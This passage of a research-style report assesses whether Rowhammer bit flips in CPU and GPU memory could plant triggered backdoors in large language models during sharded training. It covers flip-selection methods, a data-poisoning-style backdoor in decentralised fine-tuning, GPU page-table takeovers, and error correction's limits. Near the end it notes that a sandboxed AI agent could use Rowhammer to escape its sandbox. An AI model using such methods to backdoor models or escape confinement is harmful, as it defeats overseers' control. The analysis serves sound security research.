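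The problem returns as soon as the victim trains the model further. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the released models for 5,000 steps on 128 clean pictures, then made the planned flip. The flip's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 30% on average, ranging from 21% to 51% across the four models. The fine-tuned models were still unusually fragile, and a new search for bits to flip could turn them malicious with an average of 1 to 17 flips, depending on the model and the search method. But a new search needs the fine-tuned weights, which the victim may never publish.

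## What changes when the model is split across many devices?

In DeepVenom's tests, one desktop computer held the victim's whole model in memory. The largest model had 138 million weights, or about half a gigabyte in 32-bit format. Large language models need far more memory than one device has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 graphics processors (GPUs) in 21.9 days. An attacker who knew which bits to flip in such a model would also have to know which GPU holds each one.

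### Ways of dividing a model

*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to spread training over many devices. Data parallelism gives every device a full copy of the model and different examples to train on, then averages the gradients. The other methods divide the model, and large runs combine several methods.

| Method | What one device holds | What happens to a list of chosen bits |
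|---|---|---|
| By layer (pipeline parallelism) | All the weights in a block of consecutive layers | Bits in the same layer stay together |
| Within layers (tensor parallelism) | A slice of each large weight matrix | Bits in the same layer can end up on different devices |
| By expert (expert parallelism) | A few complete experts from each mixture-of-experts layer | Bits in the same expert stay together |
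| Sharding weights and optimiser state | A piece of each matrix, or of its master weights and running averages | Bits in the same matrix can end up on different devices |

When a program shards the weights, each device permanently stores only its own piece. Just before a layer runs, the devices exchange pieces so that each has the complete matrix, and they free the memory holding that full copy afterwards.

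Training systems often divide working copies and master weights differently. According to *Dion3* (2026), a group of 256 GPUs holds each working copy of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with 1.1 trillion weights. The layers are split into 16 blocks and each block's experts are spread over 16 GPUs, so each GPU holds an average of 4.3 billion weights. Master weights can be spread more thinly. Reflection's software divides the optimiser state among the GPUs, and dividing Beam's master weights evenly over all 6,144 GPUs would leave each with about 82 million, slightly fewer than in the vision transformer that DeepVenom attacked.

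Large runs also hold many copies of the working weights. In their largest test, Fan and colleagues trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Each GPU stored 1/64 of most ordinary weight matrices and 1/512 of the expert weights, so the cluster held 192 copies of those ordinary matrices and 24 copies of the expert weights. Flipping a bit in one working copy would leave the others unchanged, and the program would overwrite the altered value at the next step.

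Sharding makes the right bit harder to find, but it does not dilute a flip the way averaging does in federated learning. A sharded master weight may have only one copy, and after each step the program sends the updated value to every device that needs it. A flip in that copy would therefore spread to all the working copies.

### Twenty bits on 64 devices

Suppose a bit search picks 20 bits, and each is equally likely to be on any of 64 devices. The average number of these bits on a given device is then 20/64, or about 0.31. The chance that the device holds all 20 is (1/64)^20, or about 10^−36.

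| Chosen bits on a given device | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| One | 23% |
| Two or more | 4% |
| All 20 | About 10^−36 |

An attacker who wanted to flip all 20 bits on the list would have to reach about 17 devices on average. If the bits were in master weights spread over 6,144 devices, there would be a 97% chance that each bit was on a different device.

An attacker who could reach only one device would therefore usually flip at most one of the listed bits. That would probably achieve little, because the search selects flips that work together.

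Real lists of target bits are less scattered than this calculation assumes. The Targeted Bit Trojan takes all its bits from the last layer, and ProFlip's 12 flips on ResNet-18 were in two weights. Dividing the model by layer would leave either list on one device. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* makes the same point about deployed mixture-of-experts models, where it targets bits in the routers. Each layer's router stays on one device when the operator divides the model by layer. If the operator divides it within layers, several devices may each hold a copy of the router, and the attacker would need the same flip in every copy. The paper suggests corrupting a shared copy that the devices load from, and concludes that neither kind of division makes the attack infeasible.

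### Searching within one shard

An attacker could also avoid the problem by considering only bits that share a device. A 64th of a trillion-parameter model has 15.6 billion weights, more than the 14.8 billion in the largest model that Guo and colleagues attacked with SBFA. They ruined that model with one flip. They also found critical bits in many different layers and types of weight, so most large shards probably contain some. Sharding alone therefore does not remove the candidates for an attack that needs only one bit, because such an attack never has to span several devices.

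An attacker who searches only one shard would still need a good copy of the whole model, because a flip's score also depends on the weights in all the other shards.

An attacker also has fewer weights to choose from on each device when the flip has to last. If a program spreads a trillion master weights over 6,144 devices, each device holds about 163 million, roughly a hundredth of the 15.6 billion in the example above.

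SBFA only damages the model and does not plant a backdoor. The closest evidence that changing one part of a language model is enough to plant one comes from *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies fine-tuning in which separate participants each hold one block of layers. The attacker is one participant, who can freely change every weight in their own block but none in the others.

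Ersoy and colleagues divided a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four blocks of four layers and gave the attacker the second. The attack has two stages:

1. Before the shared run begins, the attacker trains a private copy of the public starting model to answer harmful requests that contain a trigger word. Only the weights in the attacker's block can change.
2. During the shared run, the attacker adds a tenth of the resulting change to the real block every 25 steps, until all of it is in place.

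With the trigger, the fine-tuned model answered 94% of harmful requests, compared with about 20% after fine-tuning without an attack. The backdoor had little effect on how well the model learnt its intended task of answering finance questions, and it still worked more than 60% of the time after a further round of safety training. Safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker added the whole change at once at the start, which fits DeepVenom's finding that repeated changes last longer than a single round.

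A quarter of the layers can therefore hold a lasting backdoor, but Ersoy and colleagues let the attacker change every weight in that quarter by any amount. A few bit flips give an attacker much less control, as the failed attempt to reproduce a retrained backdoor in VGG16 with 500 flips showed.

Some bit-flip backdoors, such as OneFlip, stay within one layer, but only in small image classifiers. Guo and colleagues note in the TFL paper that earlier bit-flip attacks on language models mostly degrade the model or cause general errors, and their own attack, TFL, has no trigger. None of these studies tests whether flips confined to one device's share of a large language model can create a triggered backdoor, or how many flips that would take.

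What changes may also depend on how the developer divides the model. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. A backdoor in a shard containing only experts could work only if text with the trigger reached those experts.

### Finding a weight in the cluster

The harder obstacle is knowing which weights a device holds and where they are in its memory. Small settings can change this. Fan and colleagues give the example of a matrix in DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 512 rows. When it is divided over 64 GPUs, each GPU holds 8 rows. But if the developer stores the weights in a particular 8-bit format, each GPU must hold a multiple of 32 rows, so the program adds rows of zeros that make the matrix four times as large. The first 16 GPUs then hold all the real rows, and the other 48 hold only zeros. The table shows where row 100 ends up, counting both rows and GPUs from zero.

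| How the program stores the matrix | Rows on each GPU | GPU with row 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded, 16-bit | 8 | 12 |
| Sharded, 8-bit | 32, including any zeros | 3 |
| Not sharded | 512 | All 64 |

Fan and colleagues chose the last option for their tests because sharding such a small matrix saves little memory. An attacker who knew the full architecture but not this choice could look for row 100 on the wrong GPU.

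Developers sometimes publish part of the layout, but usually after training has ended, and one model's layout is a poor guide to another's. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives figures for one phase in the training of two NVIDIA models. The developers divided Lightning's experts 8 ways and its layers into two blocks, and they divided the larger Super's experts 64 ways. These figures don't show which physical machine held which part.

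Sometimes a program calculates how to divide the weights among devices. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an algorithm assigns whole weight matrices to devices so that each device has a similar amount of optimiser work. An outsider with the same software and settings might be able to reproduce the assignment, but changing the number of devices or the size of a layer could alter it.

Some of the weights in a GPU's memory are also temporary copies, which make poor targets. Devices gather a complete matrix from its shards only around the time a layer uses it, and a flip in that matrix would not change the stored shards. Reinforcement learning adds more copies. In that phase, Reflection used up to 1,920 GPUs to train Beam and up to 8,576 to generate answers. A flip on a GPU generating answers would last only until that GPU next received new weights. It might affect some of the answers that Beam learnt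 from, but it would not alter the master weights.

Without knowing the layout, an attacker can't realistically find the weights by guessing. A GB300 has about 298 gigabytes of memory, so Beam's 6,144 GPUs had about 1.8 million gigabytes in total. One set of 32-bit master weights for Beam takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, or roughly 0.1% of that.

An attacker who only wants to cause damage can tolerate more uncertainty. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* describes CoarseHammer, which accepts a flip anywhere in certain groups of weights. For a memory module with very few vulnerable cells, the paper gives a 0.26% chance of flipping one exact bit and at least a 95% chance of flipping one or more bits in the target groups. But the attacker still has to find those groups in memory. CoarseHammer also has no trigger and targets deployed image classifiers.

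### When the job restarts

A weight can stay at the same memory address while a job runs. In one mode, the software from Fan and colleagues records a training step and replays it, keeping every buffer (a reserved area of memory) at the same address in each replay. But different matrices can use the same buffer at different times, so the contents of a fixed address can change.

Restarts are common in large runs, and they can change the weights' memory addresses and which devices hold them. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. Reflection restarted the whole job from a checkpoint when a training GPU failed. It used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, choosing the machines in the best condition and keeping the others as spares. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system for the Aurora supercomputer that replaces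 a failed machine with a spare and relaunches the run automatically.

A restart doesn't necessarily move every weight, since most of the machines may return to the same roles. But developers can also deliberately change how the model is split. Software from Fan and colleagues can load a checkpoint into a different layout because each saved piece records its position in the full matrix. Reflection used five different layouts of its training GPUs during reinforcement learning, switching between them without losing progress. An attacker who planned several rounds of flips might have to find the weights again between rounds.

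### What the published attacks had to find

DeepVenom's attacker had a much simpler search. Cai and colleagues ran the full attack on two desktop computers. The weights stayed in the same place in memory during a run, so the attacker could prepare the locations for every round of flips once, when the model loaded.

| | DeepVenom's main tests | Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One desktop computer per run | 6,144 GPUs |
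| Memory | 8 or 16 gigabytes | About 298 gigabytes per GPU |
| Largest model | 138 million weights | 501 billion weights |
| Master weights | All on one machine, in the same place throughout | Divided among GPUs |
| Restarts | None reported | 103 recoveries |

The federated version of Weight Bit Poisoning is the only published weight-flipping backdoor tested with several participants training one model. Each participant held a complete copy of the model, so the attacker never had to work out which device held which part.

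## Can an outsider flip chosen bits in accelerator memory?

An attacker who knew which bits to flip, and which device held them, would still have to make the hardware flip them. Rowhammer gives the attacker little choice over which bits flip, because vulnerable cells are sparse, differ from chip to chip and usually flip in only one direction.

### Few cells flip, and rarely where the attacker needs them

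In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) mapped the vulnerable cells in 128 megabytes of ordinary computer memory. They found 381,962, or 0.036% of the total.

Operating systems hand out memory in pages, typically 4 kilobytes each. An attacker may be able to influence which part of the chip a page of weights lands on, but can't rearrange the bits within the page. An attack that needs several flips in one page therefore needs a part of the chip with vulnerable cells in all the right positions. Tol and colleagues estimated the odds of finding one in memory with 34 vulnerable cells per page.

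| Bits that must flip in the same page | Chance of finding a suitable place in 128 megabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.003% |

The estimate counts cells that flip in either direction, so the true odds for two or three bits are even lower. The odds also depend heavily on the chip. Across 20 types of memory chip, the average number of vulnerable cells per page ranged from about 1 to 109.

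These odds rule out the Targeted Bit Trojan, which changes only the last layer. In ResNet-20 that layer fits in a single page. Of the 44 bits the attack selected there, the hardware could flip one, and the success rate fell from 95% to 5%. On ResNet-18, the hardware could flip one bit out of 95, and the success rate was 48%. When Cai and colleagues tested the same attack on a ResNet-18, the trigger achieved a similar rate without any flips, so the one flip probably added little.

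Tol and colleagues designed their own attack to need at most one flip per page. They divide the weights into groups that share no pages, choose the most influential weight in each group, and retrain only those weights, together with the trigger. They then simplify each change until a single flip can produce it.

On real hardware, 10 flips among ResNet-20's 2.2 million weight bits produced a backdoor with a 92.7% success rate. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. Tol and colleagues describe this as the first backdoor planted in a classifier with real Rowhammer flips. Larger networks needed more flips. ResNet-18 needed 99, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet needed 1,475 and lost seven points of accuracy.

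### Designing the backdoor around the chip

Hammering also causes stray flips, and Roy and colleagues measured how much these harm OneFlip, the attack that needs only one flip. They used three modules of DDR4, a common type of memory for ordinary processors, and a VGG-16 that was 93.3% accurate before the attack.

| Maker of the memory module | Pages with vulnerable cells | OneFlip's success rate | Clean accuracy after OneFlip |
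|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The OneFlip paper reported an average success rate of 99.6% and almost no loss of accuracy. Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to stray flips in sign and exponent bits.

Their own attack, ROBBIN, published in August 2026, starts from the flips that the victim's chip actually produces. The attacker maps those flips in advance, which is possible because sustained hammering makes them repeatable. The selection then works as follows:

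1. Score each page of weights against each vulnerable memory page, by adding up how much the possible flips would help the backdoor.
2. Starting with the most promising page of weights, take its 20 best memory pages, apply all the flips from each one to a copy of the model, and run the copy.
3. Keep the pairing that raises the attack success rate most, provided that clean accuracy stays above a set limit.
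4. Move to the next page of weights, and stop when the success rate reaches the target.

ROBBIN's success rate was close to 90% or higher on all three modules for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. On a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the success rate was 97.7% and accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

Part of this success came from the trigger. In one test on ResNet-20, Roy and colleagues kept the weights off all the vulnerable pages so that hammering could not change them. The success rate fell from 95% to 62% for the 8-bit network and from 90% to 49% for the 32-bit one, so the flips had added 33 and 41 percentage points. This placement is also a possible defence, but it would put 61% of the Samsung module off limits.

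ROBBIN assumes that the attacker knows every weight and that the operator loads the model once and never changes it. Training would break its pairings of weights and memory pages in several ways.

The first step uses the current value of every bit. A page holds 1,024 32-bit weights, and 72% of its bits are mantissa bits. Training soon changes many of these, so a pairing chosen at one training step would produce a different set of flips a few steps later. Most of those differences would be small, and the pairings might remain partly useful during gentle fine-tuning, when few exponents change. Pretraining changes more exponents, and the attack relies on the combined effect of dozens of pages.

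Timing is a bigger problem because the attacker has to choose the pairings before the weights enter memory. If the victim is training from scratch, no working classifier exists at that point to test a backdoor on.

### Flipping bits on a graphics processor

All of these backdoors, including DeepVenom, relied on flipping bits in CPU memory. GPUs have their own memory. Desktop and workstation cards mainly use GDDR, which sits in separate chips around the processor. Server GPUs, such as those in large training clusters, mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers. Almost all successful bit-flip attacks on GPUs so far have targeted GDDR6, one generation of GDDR.

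The first was *GPUHammer*, which produced just eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. The researchers used four of them against image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two landed on the top exponent bit and cut accuracy to about 0.1% or less. The other two landed in the mantissa and had almost no effect. The researchers could not choose which weight to hit, so they made 50 attempts per model, each with the weights in a different position, and reported the worst damage. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

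Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in the spring of 2026. Researchers tested GDDRHammer and GeForge on 25 cards with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The researchers could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. The *GeForge slides* show that the RTX 3060, a common desktop model, was one of the vulnerable cards.

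*GPUThor*, published in August 2026, greatly increased the number of flips. All the figures in this table are estimates from tests on part of each card's memory, with error correction turned off.

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
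| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The A5000's rate approaches the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the strongest attack on DDR4 has achieved. But only about one in 23,000 of the A5000's memory cells flips, so an attacker who wants to flip a particular weight bit still has to influence where the victim's data goes in memory.

None of these GPU studies planted a backdoor, so it is still unclear whether an attacker could flip a whole list of chosen weight bits in GPU memory.

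### Taking over the machine instead

Most of the 2026 attacks instead target the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory and are stored in that same memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in a page table to give their own program access to memory it should not have had. They could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

They used this access to copy the weights of a language model and the secret keys of an encryption program, and they also took control of the host computer. By altering a single branch in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, they cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as high as 80% to zero. FrameFlip did the same kind of damage to a library for CPUs.

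That last step worked even with the IOMMU turned on. The IOMMU restricts which areas of main memory a device such as a GPU can use. GDDRHammer and GeForge could also take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off, which is the default on many machines, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. GPUThor's higher flip rate cut the takeover to about a minute on each of the four cards tested, from up to 22 hours with GPUHammer's method.

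An attacker with this much control would no longer need vulnerable memory cells to happen to line up with the weight bits they want to flip. They could read the current weights and write any values they liked, so keeping the weights secret would offer little protection on that machine. They would still reach only the part of the model stored there. Lin and colleagues did not try this on a model in training.

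### What error correction stops, reports and misses

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each block of data, and the processor uses them to test whether the data has changed when it reads the block. NVIDIA does not publish the details, but *GPUThor* worked out that GDDR6 cards have one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which hold four 32-bit weights or eight bfloat16 weights. How ECC handles flipped bits depends on how many are in the same block.

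| Flips in one block | What the memory does | Likely effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error and counts it | None |
| Two | Detects the error but cannot correct it | The program stops and later resumes from a checkpoint, without the flips |
| Three or more | May mistake them for a single error and wrongly change another bit | The run continues with wrong values |

ECC is particularly effective against the backdoors that are easiest to produce in hardware. OneFlip uses one flip and Tol and colleagues use at most one per page, so ECC would correct every intended flip. An undetected change requires at least three flips in the same few weights. In GPUThor's example, ECC then wrongly "corrected" a fourth bit, whose position depended on the other three.

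Such groups are rare. With ECC off, the four cards produced about 189,000 flips. 387 blocks had two flips and only two blocks had three, both on the A5000.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because they rented the other cards from cloud providers that did not allow it. In about half a gigabyte of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, roughly one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. They also found one silent error, which the card wrongly reported as corrected.

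Those few errors were still enough to take over the host. The silent error worked with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 could be used with the IOMMU off, because the card let programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. Finding suitable cells without setting off an alarm took about four days. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000.

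ECC can also warn the operator. Hammering normally causes many single errors, so a sudden rise in the count of corrected errors can reveal an attack. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. On the A6000, ECC slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and uses about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on workstation cards.

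After GPUThor, NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. The notice advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor error counts and restrict untrusted programs, according to The Next Web. The researchers say a full fix requires new hardware, such as memory that can correct several flips at once.

### The evidence on high-bandwidth memory

Laboratory tests show that Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips, an older generation, and found bit flips in every row they tested on every chip. In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits (3%) flipped, which Olgun and colleagues consider enough for a practical attack.

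Vulnerability to bit flips varied between chips, and it often varied more within a single chip. HBM is divided into channels that work independently, and the most vulnerable channel in a chip could have about twice the flip rate of the least vulnerable.

Flips were much easier to produce in the laboratory than they would be on a working GPU. Olgun and colleagues mounted the chips on programmable test boards, which let them control every command sent to the memory. They turned off ECC and the regular refresh that restores each cell's charge. Turning off the refresh also disabled the chip's built-in protection against Rowhammer. In a separate experiment on one chip, they found that this protection follows undocumented rules and an attacker could bypass it.

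Researchers running ordinary programs on GPUs with HBM have not found any bit flips. GPUHammer found none on an A100, a server GPU with HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2. The A30 test covered only one gigabyte of memory and used methods developed for GDDR6.

GPUHammer suggests that these attempts may have failed because the A100's memory needs more hammering before it flips, or because it has a built-in defence that the paper's methods cannot evade. Some HBM also has error correction inside the memory chip, which could fix single flips before any program reads the data, so flips may have occurred undetected.

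Newer server GPUs use HBM3 or HBM3e memory, which supports error correction inside the chip. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors turn it on automatically where they have it, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This makes an attack harder but does not rule one out, since three flips in the same block could still cause a silent error. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell as possibly affected.

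The Next Web asks whether GPUThor's takeover could work on the A100, which was used to train many earlier models. GPUThor argues that the A100's error correction would miss a triple flip, as the A6000's did. But an attacker would first have to cause a triple flip, and nobody in these studies has caused even a single visible flip on an A100.

### Whose programs share the memory?

Because Rowhammer works only on nearby rows, the attacker's program must use the same memory chip as the victim's data. None of the GPU attacks described here would work for an attacker who can only send requests to a model over the internet.

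GPUHammer assumes a time-shared GPU, on which programs from different customers take turns while their data stays in memory. It says that either of two NVIDIA features would block its attack on another customer's data. Multi-Instance GPU divides a server GPU so that each customer has separate memory channels, and confidential computing reserves whole GPUs for one customer's virtual machine.

Sharing the GPU matters less for an attack on page tables, because an ordinary user's program can attack the computer it is running on even if nobody else is renting the GPU. GPUThor demonstrated its takeover under this assumption, with ECC on.

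| Where the training runs | How an outsider's program could reach the same memory | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation GPU shared by several customers | By renting time on the same card | Bit flips, sabotage and takeover on GDDR6 |
| Server GPU divided with Multi-Instance GPU | Through the host or through software the victim runs, since other customers use separate memory channels | No flips in the HBM of server GPUs |
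| Whole GPU rented by one customer | Through software the customer chooses to run | Takeover by an ordinary program on an A6000, even with ECC |
| Developer's own training cluster | Through software or staff inside the developer's systems | No flips in the HBM of server GPUs |

A large training run normally occupies whole machines, so no other customer is running a program there that could attack it. But outside code can still get in. The Next Web's examples are a package that a training script downloads and an AI agent working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions.

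Rowhammer's usefulness then depends on that code's permissions. A malicious package that runs as part of the training program can already read and change the weights, so it does not need a hardware fault. Sandboxed code does not have that access, and Rowhammer could let it escape if the sandbox used vulnerable GPU memory. The code would also have to be running on a machine that held part of the model.

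The risk on rented hardware varies widely. A company that rents thousands of complete servers for pretraining faces much the same risk as one that owns its cluster, provided the cloud company keeps other customers off those machines. A small fine-tuning job on a time-shared A5000 with ECC off is far more exposed. The attacker may be able to download the public starting model, the whole model can fit on one card, and the card uses the type of memory in which researchers have produced the most flips.
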